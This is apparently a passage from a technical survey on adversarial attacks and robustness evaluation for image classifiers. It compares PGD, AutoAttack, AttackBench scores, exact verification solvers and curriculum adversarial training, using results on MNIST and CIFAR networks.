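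Solvers have improved a lot since 2017, when Carlini and colleagues worked with a network of 20,000 weights. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition of the field's annual competition, which included CIFAR-100 classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. For another of the competition's benchmarks, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with methods meant to make proofs of robustness possible, then ran the winning solver on 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The solver still left 2,994 of the 60,000 cases undecided. On the worst network, a CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of 2/255, it ran out of time on 14.3% of the images, and those failures alone used almost 400 hours.

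Each of those checks covers only one budget, so finding a minimum distance would take several per image. The networks also lost accuracy in exchange for being easy to check. The two trained for the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 left only 1.3% of cases undecided, but their clean accuracy was about 57%. Calling the checks "exact" needs a small qualification, because solvers typically model networks with real numbers, while the networks run on rounded ones. The competition includes a benchmark with deliberately hidden adversarial examples, to catch solvers that wrongly report a proof of robustness.

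### How far attacks fall short of the minimum

Carlini and colleagues took ten images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tried to make a network classify each one as each of the nine other digits. They used the attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016, which searches for a small perturbation by minimising its size plus a penalty for not yet reaching the wrong label. They ran the attack 90 times on each of two networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training following Mądry and colleagues.

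| Network | Runs the solver finished | Average distance, attack | Average distance, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Adversarial training | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |

The solver's examples were on average about 12% closer to the original input than the attack's, for both networks, but the gap was much larger in some cases. On the adversarially trained network, the minimum distance for a digit 9 was between 21% and 47% below what the attack had found, depending on the target label. In the most extreme cases, the gradient initially pointed away from the nearest error, and the attack ended up in an inferior local minimum. A small initial step towards the true minimum was enough to correct the attack's direction, but random initial steps didn't help much. This matters for PGD, which often relies on random starting points to avoid poor local minima.

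The same runs give unusually strong evidence that adversarial training makes a network more robust. On the 35 runs that finished for both networks, it raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Because these are true minima (to within 0.001), the gain holds against any attack, including future ones. The attack's shortfall was also about the same for both networks, so adversarial training had not simply made errors harder to find. But in 7 of the 35 runs, it reduced the minimum distance, by 12.8% on average.

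Marro and Lombardi ran a much larger test, with about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and nine networks per dataset, some of them adversarially trained. They compared the exact minimum distance with the smallest distance found by a pool of six attacks plus random noise. On average, the pool overestimated the minimum by 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. A straight line fitted to the pool's distances explained over 99% of the variation in the exact distances, so a user could correct for most of the error. A faster setting of the same attacks did about as well and took roughly eight hours on one desktop computer, whereas the whole exact study took about 45,000 processor-core hours.

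Attacks probably come slightly less close to the minimum than these encouraging numbers suggest. Marro and Lombardi had to leave out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases in which the solver didn't reach a proven minimum, and attacks may do worst on those cases. Their networks had at most 80,000 parameters, and the best CIFAR-10 network labelled only 56% of unaltered images correctly. No one yet knows whether attacks come as close on large, accurate networks, because no one can compute the minimum for enough images on them.

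### AttackBench and the best-known perturbation

For large networks, researchers usually replace the minimum with the smallest perturbation that any available attack has found. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to rank attacks. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, collected from software libraries and the attacks' inventors, on five CIFAR-10 networks, and 35 of those implementations on four ImageNet networks. The reference for each image is the smallest distance that any of the attacks reached.

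Their optimality score compares whole curves of robust accuracy. Let ρ be the network's clean accuracy and $\rho_a(\epsilon)$ its robust accuracy under attack a with budget ε. Let $\epsilon_0$ be the smallest budget at which the reference brings robust accuracy down to zero. The area under the curve and the score are

$$A_a=\int_0^{\epsilon_0}\rho_a(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon,\qquad \xi_a=\frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0-A_a}{\rho\,\epsilon_0-A_*}$$

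where $A_*$ is the area for the reference. An attack that never succeeds within $\epsilon_0$ scores 0, and one that matches the reference on every image scores 1.

Suppose there are five test images, one of which the network gets wrong without any attack. The distances, in units of 1/255, are these:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best known | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
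| Attack under test | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 12 |

Clean accuracy is 0.8 and $\epsilon_0$ is 8, so their product is 6.4. The area under each curve is the average distance, with anything above 8 counted as 8. This area is 4.0 for the reference and 4.4 for the attack, so the score is (6.4 − 4.4)/(6.4 − 4.0) = 0.83.

An attack can score well and still do much worse than the reference at the one budget that matters to a user. At 6/255, the attack in this example leaves 40% of the images correctly classified, twice as many as the reference does. The score also depends heavily on the most robust image. If the best-known distance for image 5 were 80 and the attack matched it, the score would rise to 0.99 even if the results on the other four images stayed the same.

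To keep the comparison fair, Cinà and colleagues limit each attack to 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward and backward passes. A wrapper around the network counts the passes. Once the attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns correct labels and zero gradients so that further steps have no effect, and it keeps the best example found so far. Attacks such as PGD need a perturbation budget set in advance, so Cinà and colleagues search for one. They double or halve the budget until they have one at which the attack succeeds and one at which it fails, and then narrow the range between them. The ten runs of this search share the 2,000 passes, which leaves PGD about 100 steps per run.

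Under the L-infinity norm on CIFAR-10, the two highest-scoring attacks were versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The version that targets several wrong classes in turn scored 97.6%, and the plain version scored 97.5%. FGSM scored 62.9%. For other norms, the top attacks included σ-zero, which changes as few pixel values as possible, and DDN, which keeps the perturbation's Euclidean length small. Members of the AttackBench team helped invent both, but the code is public, so anyone can rerun the comparison. Standard adversarial training usually uses a fixed step size, but none of the top-ranked attacks did.

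Some of the widest gaps were between versions of the same attack. For perturbations measured by the sum of their absolute changes (the L1 norm), APGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in the ART library. ART restarts the attack five times by default, while the original runs it once, so ART's version reached the cap on passes before it had searched small budgets. Its low score was due as much to the cap as to a fault in the code. On ImageNet, the original scored lower, with 39.1% under L-infinity against 97% for the AdvLib library's version. The original maximised cross-entropy, while AdvLib's version used a loss based on differences between the network's output scores. Cinà and colleagues also found bugs, such as a version of the DeepFool attack that crashed on certain labels. A paper that compares its new attack with a badly configured old one can therefore wrongly report an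 improvement.

### Why a best-known reference flatters

If the pool contained only FGSM and two-step PGD, the best-known distance for the two-pixel image would be 0.075, and PGD would look perfect even though the true minimum is 0.057. Any successful perturbation is at least as large as the true minimum, so the gap between an attack's result and the best-known one can never exceed its gap from the true minimum. If the true minima for the four correctly classified images in the five-image example were 1, 3, 5 and 8, the attack's score would be 0.67 instead of 0.83.

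There is one exception, an artifact of the formula. A better result on the most robust image lowers $\epsilon_0$, which can raise an attack's score. For example, if three correctly classified images have best-known distances of 1, 5 and 6, an attack that succeeds only on the first, at distance 1, scores 0.83. If someone then finds a perturbation of size 5 for the third image, the score rises to 1, although the attack still fails on two of the three images. With thousands of test images, this effect should be small.

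It is hard to say how far the smallest perturbation found by attacks will exceed the smallest that exists. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) took the smallest perturbations that AutoAttack had found in 120 MNIST cases and used a solver to look for smaller ones, lowering the limit by 2% at a time. The solver succeeded in 53.3% of cases, with an average reduction of 26.3% and a maximum of 58%, whereas Marro and Lombardi found a gap of only a few per cent. One likely reason for the difference is that their pool included several attacks designed to minimise distance, while AutoAttack normally tests a fixed budget. Even within a fixed budget, PGD misses some adversarial examples that a solver finds, according to *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017).

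Scores of this kind go out of date because each better attack changes the reference for all the others. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes a leaderboard that researchers can keep updating. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes that optimality depends on the chosen pool and on the network, and also rates combinations of attacks that share one limit on the number of passes.

### Strength for a fixed amount of computation

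During training, the practical question is often how strong an example one can afford. The obvious way to save is to take fewer PGD steps. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, argue that this wastes computation, because much of what a network calculates hardly changes from one step to the next. They treat every layer at every step as a separate decision:

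$$\max_{\Delta}\ \ell\big(x(\Delta),y\big)\quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{t,l}\delta_{tl}\,c_{tl}\le B$$

Here $c_{tl}$ is the computation needed for layer l at step t, and B is the limit on total computation. The entry $\delta_{tl}$ of the table Δ is 1 if the attack computes that layer afresh and 0 if it reuses the stored output, and x(Δ) is the resulting example. Stopping early is one choice of Δ, so the best choice produces an example at least as strong as the best early stop does. But with 20 steps and 18 layers there are 2³⁶⁰ choices, and a practical method is not guaranteed to find a good one.

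Hou and colleagues rerun a layer only if its input has changed by at least a set fraction since the previous step. Otherwise, they reuse its stored output. That output doesn't depend on the current image, which would normally cut off the gradient, so they manually pass an approximate gradient back through the layer. They measured the attack's strength by the network's accuracy under attack, and its computation as a fraction of that needed for 20 ordinary steps. With the same amount of computation, their attack lowered accuracy more than PGD did on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, most clearly when little computation was allowed.

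They also tried it in adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The threshold for reuse started at 0.1 and fell to zero over 200 epochs, so the early examples took less computation but were weak, and later ones were more precise. With a medium rate of decline, the threshold reached 0.027 halfway through training. The resulting network nearly matched the best clean and robust accuracy of standard adversarial training with under 30% of the computation. The saving in training time is probably smaller, because the method still does the backward calculation for a layer whose forward calculation it skips. Robust accuracy also dropped sharply between epochs 25 and 50 before it recovered, so stopping training early could produce a much worse network.

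### What fits inside a training loop

| Measure | What it needs | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum distance | A solver that can handle the network | Seconds to hours per image | How high the loss goes at larger budgets |
| AttackBench score | A large pool of attacks | Up to 2,000 passes per image for every attack | Errors that the whole pool overlooks |
| Accuracy at fixed computation | An attack and a count of its operations | One attack run per cost level | How far the examples are from the strongest |
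| Stationary condition | The gradient at the example | At most one more gradient per example | Better examples elsewhere in the budget |

PGD-10 uses 20 passes per image, so an attack that uses the full AttackBench allowance takes 100 times as much computation. If the time Zheng and colleagues reported for PGD-10 grew by the same factor, one attack would take about 126 days to generate the examples for a single CIFAR-10 training run, and the reference needs a pool of attacks. Exact solvers are even less practical, because the network changes after every batch and their earlier solutions no longer apply.

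That leaves the stationary condition and the amount of computation as practical measures for routinely controlling training. The amount of computation is already known, but it doesn't measure how strong an example is, since the same ten steps can produce a strong example for one image and a weak one for the next. The stationary condition gives each example its own score. The measures that need more computation are more useful for checking these two on a sample of images from a few saved stages of training. Marro and Lombardi's public dataset, UG100, contains exact and approximate examples that allow a first check without running a solver, though only for their small networks.

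## Why do standard attacks find only weak examples against robust networks?

PGD can fail to change a network's answer for two reasons. Either it missed a damaging example within the budget, or it found the worst example in the budget and the network still answered correctly. FGSM failed for the first reason on the two-pixel image (0.5, 0.5) and for the second on (0.9, 0.1), where the network answered correctly even at the exact maximum.

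Robust accuracy mixes the two, because an image survives an attack in either case:

$$\text{accuracy under attack}=\text{share of images that no attack can break}+\text{share that this attack missed}$$

If PGD is missing strong examples, a better attack would supply them for training, but if the network correctly classifies every input within the perturbation budget, there are none to find. On networks from standard adversarial training, later tests lowered measured accuracy by a few percentage points, so most of the apparent robustness has held up. The drop was far larger for many other defences.

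### The case that PGD finds the maximum

Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD comes close to solving the inner maximisation. For five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, without outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the budget, and the loss dipped between them, so there are many separate maxima of nearly the same height. Because none of the restarts found a much higher loss than the rest, they conjectured that other attacks using only gradients wouldn't find one either.

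The final losses were also much lower on the adversarially trained networks than on the ordinary ones. If PGD came close to the maximum loss on both kinds of network, its examples were weak because the adversarially trained networks were robust.

This evidence is limited because all the runs used the same method and loss, so they may miss the same maxima. The paper acknowledges that isolated, much higher maxima could exist. A random restart finds such a maximum only if it begins in its basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the attack climbs to it. If a basin fills one part in 100,000 of the permitted region, there is still a 37% chance that 100,000 random restarts all miss it. Because an MNIST image has 784 pixels, a basin could fill a far smaller fraction of the region than that.

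In the two-pixel classifier, PGD can miss an adversarial example because of where it starts. With a budget of 0.12, the corner (0.38, 0.38) has a loss of 1.061 and fools the classifier. The opposite corner, (0.62, 0.62), is also a local maximum, but its loss is only 0.652 and the classifier still answers A there. If PGD takes very small steps, it ends at this second corner whenever the two starting brightnesses add up to more than 1.075, which happens for 24% of random starts. Those starts fail even though the image's minimum distance, 0.057, is less than half the budget.

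Restarts made a difference in Mądry and colleagues' own tests as well. Their MNIST network, with a budget of 0.3, had these accuracies:

| PGD steps | One start | Twenty starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

This is compatible with the narrow spread of losses, because a small difference in loss can decide whether a borderline image is misclassified. PGD can therefore maximise the loss well and still miss a fair number of errors.

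### Which examples PGD misses

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake checked PGD against a search that covers the whole budget. They wrote the network as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that the input x of a ReLU unit can vary between a negative number l and a positive number u within the budget. Its output y then gets a companion variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

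$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge x,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le x-l(1-a)$$

The constraints force y to be 0 when a is 0 and to equal x when a is 1, so they reproduce the ReLU exactly. The rest of the network is linear or can be written in a similar way. A solver can then determine whether any permitted image gives a wrong class a higher score than the correct one. If the constraints have no solution, no such image exists, and the original image is provably robust.

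The difficulty depends mainly on how many units need such a variable. Many don't, because the solver can show beforehand that they stay on, or stay off, for every permitted image. In one MNIST network with 4,804 units, an average of only 121 units per image could switch between on and off, and the solver took an average of 3.5 seconds per image.

Tjeng and colleagues settled every test image for four versions of this network, each trained for a different budget:

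| Budget | Error, unaltered images | Error under PGD | Exact error | Breakable images that PGD broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |

The last column is calculated from the other three and excludes images that the network misclassified without any attack. At the largest budget, PGD failed to fool the network on more than two in five of the images where it could have succeeded.

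In an appendix, the researchers grouped the breakable images by minimum distance, in intervals of 0.01, and counted how often PGD succeeded from one random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when the minimum distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached the budget. At the same minimum distance, PGD succeeded less often against networks trained for larger budgets, provided the distance was well below the smaller of the budgets compared.

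Tjeng and colleagues explain PGD's misses by basins of attraction. From one random start, PGD's chance of success equals the share of the permitted region that lies in the basin of some misclassified image. When the nearest error is close to the original, errors usually fill more of the region and their basins are larger. When the nearest error is only just inside the budget, there may be one small pocket of errors near the edge. This also fits the comparison between networks, if each attack used the budget for which the network was trained. With a larger budget, the permitted region is larger, so a pocket of the same size takes up less of it. They did not measure the basins directly, and one start per image gives only a coarse estimate, but the explanation is plausible. It also suggests that placing as many errors as possible just inside the budget could make a network look robust to PGD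 when it is not.

These four networks came from certified training, which lowers a provable upper limit on the worst loss and doesn't use PGD. The one adversarially trained network that the solver settled completely shows no sign that PGD training makes matters worse, as it might by removing the errors that PGD finds and leaving the others. At a budget of 0.1, its error was 9.03% under PGD and 9.74% exactly, so PGD broke 88% of the breakable images, about the same share as on the certified network.

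The misses in the table matter less for training than they appear to. If an image's worst point is only just misclassified, an attack that narrowly fails to cause an error may still find a point with almost the highest possible loss. That point is nearly as good a training example as the strongest one, even though the attack counts as a complete failure in the test. Tjeng and colleagues counted errors rather than measuring losses, so their results don't show how many misses were of this kind.

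### Low scores early in training

The first-order stationary condition seems to offer another way to check whether PGD is falling short. Wang and colleagues recorded it at epochs 10, 60 and 100 of 120-epoch training runs on CIFAR-10. They trained two networks on PGD-10 examples, one with steps of a quarter of the budget and the other with steps of an eighth. For both networks, the scores were clearly lower at epoch 10 than later, and their distribution was almost the same at epochs 60 and 100.

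Wang and colleagues conclude that PGD finds well-converged examples easily early in training and less easily later. They suspect that the network overfits to these strong early examples. In support, they report that using FGSM for the first 20 epochs made the final network more robust.

However, a score can also be low because the loss is flat, since the score is at most 2ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. Dividing the two-pixel margin by ten roughly simulates a network that has learned little and whose outputs hardly vary. The unaltered image (0.5, 0.5) then scores 0.025 instead of 0.213, and even the strongest example within a budget of 0.1 raises the loss only from 0.678 to 0.713.

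The low scores at epoch 10 may therefore come from well-converged examples, small gradients or both. Dividing each score by ε‖g‖₁ would help to distinguish these causes, because an unaltered image gets a ratio of exactly 1 however flat the loss is, while a well-converged example gets a ratio near zero. Wang and colleagues report only the raw scores. The FGSM result doesn't show which cause is responsible either, since weak early examples could help for reasons unrelated to convergence.

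The later rise in the score is ambiguous in the same way. The positive scores at epochs 60 and 100 show that PGD-10 could have raised the loss further, but steeper gradients would increase the score even if the attack got as close to its maximum as before.

### Step size, steps and restarts

PGD misses some adversarial examples because of how people set it up. Croce and Hein (2020) identified several such causes in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and designed AutoAttack to address them without user tuning.

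One cause is the fixed step size. Large steps can jump back and forth across a maximum, and very small ones may never get far from the start. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum, which carries over part of the previous move, at seven fixed step sizes from twice the budget to a hundredth of it. The loss typically levelled off below the value their own method reached, so a loss that has stopped rising is weak evidence that an attack has found the maximum.

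Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with steps of 2ε, which can cross the whole permitted region, and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, these checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the last check left it unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it returns to the best point found so far. The long early stretch between checks gives APGD time to explore the region, and it uses the shorter later ones to refine the best point.

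Adapting the step size helps only a little on average. With the cross-entropy loss, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% across 43 networks, and APGD left 54.00%. For a particular defence, the settings can matter far more. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that tripling PGD's step size reduced the robust accuracy of an ensemble of CIFAR-10 networks from the published 48% to 26%. Raising the number of steps to 50 then lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps lowered it to 10%, after which more steps made no difference.

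AutoAttack gives each gradient-based attack 100 steps per run, and its cross-entropy version of APGD has no random restarts. Croce and Hein preferred to use the computation for different kinds of attack, because repeated runs of one attack share the same weaknesses.

Loss curves can also mislead when the attack budget changes. In a small study, *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) compared two adversarially trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Under PGD-20 with a budget of 0.1, their average losses ended close together, at 0.388 and 0.440. Their accuracies at that budget were also close, at 75.3% and 73.0%, but at a budget of 0.2 one network kept 68.2% accuracy and the other only 8.4%. The paper concludes that loss curves don't reliably show robustness, but the result mainly shows that a loss curve for one budget is a poor guide to robustness at a larger one.

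### The choice of loss

The loss that PGD maximises mattered more than the step size. The cross-entropy gradient can vanish when a network is almost certain of the right answer, as in the failed attacks that Lee and Chandrakasan examined, which leaves PGD without a direction. Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues, where almost every gradient component was zero. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant, which changes none of its answers, made PGD much more effective.

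One alternative is to maximise the negative margin, as Carlini and Wagner did, but this margin loss still grows and shrinks with the scale of the outputs. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by another difference between scores, and call the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's output score for class i, y is the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class has a score of 5 and the next two have 3 and 1, the DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by a thousand leaves it at −0.5. Switching APGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average accuracy of the 43 networks from 54.00% to 48.53%, a drop over six times as large as the one from the adaptive step size.

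An attack can also target one wrong class at a time. If it always pushes towards whichever wrong class is currently ahead, it may overlook another that is easier to reach. AutoAttack runs a version of the DLR loss against nine wrong classes in turn. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, had already tried a similar approach on the networks that Mądry and colleagues released. It left 88.36% accuracy on MNIST and 44.03% on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.3% and 45.8% under the strongest direct attacks in the original paper, so the conjecture that PGD was nearly sufficient largely held for these networks.

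### Gradient masking

Vanishing gradients are one form of gradient masking, which makes a network look more robust than it is. Another is a jagged loss surface, where the slope at one point gives little information about the loss a short distance away, as in the unstable TRADES runs of Li and colleagues. Masking is a problem because all gradient-based tests can fail together, and their agreement then looks like evidence that the network is robust.

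An attack that doesn't follow gradients can show that standard attacks overestimate a network's robustness. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) used such an attack, designed for ReLU networks, in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*. Robust accuracy under their attack was similar to or significantly lower than under PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

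Two of AutoAttack's four attacks serve this purpose. Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps those changes that help. It uses only the network's output scores and tries up to 5,000 changes. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. It uses the gradients of the output scores, so a vanishing cross-entropy gradient doesn't stop it. The other two attacks are APGD with cross-entropy and APGD with the targeted DLR loss.

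These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, that Croce and Hein measured on the released networks, which differ slightly from those in the original papers:

| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.5 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 89.6 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
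| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 84.9 | 55.3 | 53.1 | 53.5 | 59.4 | 53.1 | 56.4 |
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

APGD with the cross-entropy loss is almost useless on the network by Atzmon and colleagues, while the other attacks work. FAB fails completely on the last network in the table, and both versions of APGD are weakened, but random search cuts the network's accuracy to 20.4%. On the CIFAR-10 networks by Mądry and colleagues and from TRADES, gradient-based attacks work much better than random search, as one would expect without gradient masking. The result on the MNIST network is less clear, since Square Attack works slightly better than the other attacks.

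### How far published figures fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent defence papers, excluding defences that use randomness. Accuracy was below the published figure for all but one. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. The exception was 0.03 points above its published figure, and its creators had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

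The corrections to the networks by Mądry and colleagues and to TRADES were between 1 and 3.5 points. Several newer defences that claimed to improve on the network by Mądry and colleagues turned out to be less robust than it, and the best ones were themselves variations on adversarial training. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and don't present it as the strongest possible attack. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes that AutoAttack has since become standard.

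### Combining losses in a single run

Much of the later work tries to match the strength of AutoAttack's targeted attacks with less computation. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) switches between losses during one run of PGD. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under attack was 47.14% with cross-entropy alone, 46.62% with the margin loss and 47.62% with DLR. Combining cross-entropy with DLR lowered it to 44.53%, and combining all three lowered it to 44.50%. Combining the margin loss with DLR was no stronger than the margin loss alone, perhaps because the two are similar.

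MOS-Attack, from 2025, optimises several losses at once. A simpler recipe followed in April 2026, when Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, used cross-entropy only to initialise APGD and then switched to the untargeted DLR loss. A refined version adds a few early steps that push the image away from a class the network considers unlikely. It stops these steps once the choice of class has settled down. On a CIFAR-10 network with 92.4% clean accuracy, the results were:

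| Attack | Accuracy left | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 |
| APGD, untargeted DLR | 68.23% | 276 |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 |
| The same with extra early steps | 67.44% | 275 |
| DLR, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 274 |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 |

The refined attack comes within 0.15 points of the targeted one in a seventh of the time. The order of the losses matters, which suggests that cross-entropy is useful for choosing an initial direction and DLR for crossing the boundary to a wrong class. The benefit is mostly speed. Running both attacks lowered accuracy only to 67.25%, so the refined attack found few errors that the targeted one had missed. Al-Najjar and Jelasity used 100 steps, ten times as many as PGD-10 uses in training, and tested only fully trained networks.

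### What the strongest attacks still miss

Proofs of robustness limit how much AutoAttack can be missing. The most robust MNIST network in Croce and Hein's comparison came from certified training. Its accuracy was 93.96% under AutoAttack, and a proof guarantees at least 93.32%. AutoAttack can therefore have missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the test images, so almost all of the robustness it measured for this network is real.

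The limit is much looser for adversarially trained networks, because proofs about them are harder. In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked an MNIST network with a perturbation budget of 0.3, using AutoAttack and two other PGD attacks, each with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps. These broke 2,271 of the 10,000 test images. A solver proved another 6,746 robust, and the network had misclassified 367 before any attack. The attacks could not break the remaining 616 images, and the solver could not prove them robust.

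For the 616 undecided images, Zhang and colleagues searched through the on-off patterns of the ReLU units instead of the pixels. Their attack fixes some units as on or off, computes a limit on how bad the network's answer can get under that pattern, and focuses on patterns where an error still seems possible. It also starts from inputs that almost fooled the network in ordinary attacks, and lets the solver change the units on which those inputs disagree. It broke 32 of the images, at an average of almost three minutes each. A general-purpose solver with the same one-hour limit per image broke 20. These searches therefore broke few images that the ordinary attacks had missed, compared with the 2,271 those attacks had broken, but more than 550 images remain undecided.

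## Can the number of attack steps set the difficulty of training?

Standard adversarial training runs PGD for the same number of steps in every epoch. Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) introduced the first explicit strength schedule in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*. They started with no attack steps and added them one at a time. They thought that strong attacks from the start made a network overfit. When they ran standard training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaked at about 45% and then fell, while it kept rising on training images.

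Their best CIFAR-10 network kept 69.27% accuracy under the worst of many attacks, compared with 46.18% for standard training. But nearly all of that gain depends on rounding the pixel values and probably doesn't reflect real robustness. Without the rounding, the schedule produced less robust networks than standard training did.

### How the lessons work

Cai and colleagues define an attack's strength as how close it comes to the highest loss possible within the budget ε, and they assume that more PGD steps bring it closer. Their PGD-K starts from the unaltered image and takes K steps of size ε/K, so no pixel can change by more than ε. PGD-1 is therefore the same as FGSM.

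The network trains in a series of lessons, starting with unaltered images in lesson 0, then PGD-1 examples in lesson 1, PGD-2 examples in lesson 2, and so on. The last lesson was number 7 on CIFAR-10 and number 10 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. After each epoch, the algorithm attacks validation images with every number of steps used so far. An image counts as correct only if the network labels all of these versions correctly. Once this accuracy has not improved for 10 epochs, the algorithm restores the parameters from the best epoch and moves on to the next lesson.

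Suppose accuracy in lesson 3 peaks at epoch 42. Training continues until epoch 52, then returns to the parameters from epoch 42 and starts on four-step attacks. Each lesson thus discards 10 epochs, or 80 over the eight lessons for CIFAR-10. Validation adds more computation. In lesson 7, it needs 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 attack steps per image. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticise the method for this overhead in *Ignition Phase*, although Cai and colleagues report that the lessons shortened training considerably.

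When a ResNet-50 network was trained on SVHN with the lessons alone, its accuracy under PGD-6 was almost 100% after lesson 7 but fell below 10% during lesson 9, which Cai and colleagues describe as catastrophic forgetting. PGD-6 and PGD-9 have the same budget, so a network that answered correctly throughout that budget would withstand both. This network had apparently learned to handle only the points where the current attack ended.

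To prevent forgetting, Cai and colleagues added batch mixing, which divides each batch equally among the strengths used so far. With 200 images per batch, each batch in lesson 7 contains 25 unaltered images and 25 examples from each of PGD-1 to PGD-7.

They also added quantisation, which rounds each colour value to one of 16 levels (4 bits) before the image enters the network. They reasoned that a long attack would then often produce the same rounded image as a short one, which the network could already label correctly. Fewer levels would make these matches more common but would also remove more detail from the image, and 4 bits worked best.

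### What each part contributed

For the final test, an image counted as robust only if the network withstood the Carlini-Wagner attack, PGD with 1 to 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, and examples made against other networks. The results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | All attacks | All attacks, with quantisation | PGD of up to seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45.39% | 46.27% | 45.78% |
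| Lessons | 41.09% | 62.78% | 67.48% |
| Mixing without lessons | 38.69% | 39.90% | – |
| Lessons and mixing | 2.85% | 65.93% | 73.36% |

A network trained with mixing but without lessons is close to a random-order control, because it sees all eight strengths from the start. Adding the lessons lowered accuracy from 38.69% to 2.85% without quantisation, but raised it from 39.90% to 65.93% with quantisation. Cai and colleagues conclude from the quantised results that the curriculum is useful, but that conclusion depends on whether those scores are reliable.

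The control isn't perfect either, because the lessons also change the proportions of the mixture. If every lesson lasted equally long, unaltered images would make up 34% of training examples with lessons and 12.5% without them. PGD-7 examples would make up 1.6% with lessons and 12.5% without.

### Robust to seven steps, but not to more

The network trained with lessons and mixing withstood every PGD attack of up to seven steps on 73.36% of images, but it withstood the full set of attacks on only 2.85%. On about 70% of images, it withstood the attacks it had trained on but failed against at least one other attack with the same budget. For standard training, the same two figures differ by 0.4 percentage points.

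One plausible cause is that the training attacks reach few points. Without a random start, PGD-K always produces the same example for a given image and network. Each pixel's change in brightness normally ends at one of K + 1 evenly spaced values between −ε and ε. A network could learn the right answer at the end points of seven such attacks and still make errors elsewhere in the budget. Random starts would make it harder for the network to learn only those points, because the examples would vary from epoch to epoch. Cai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

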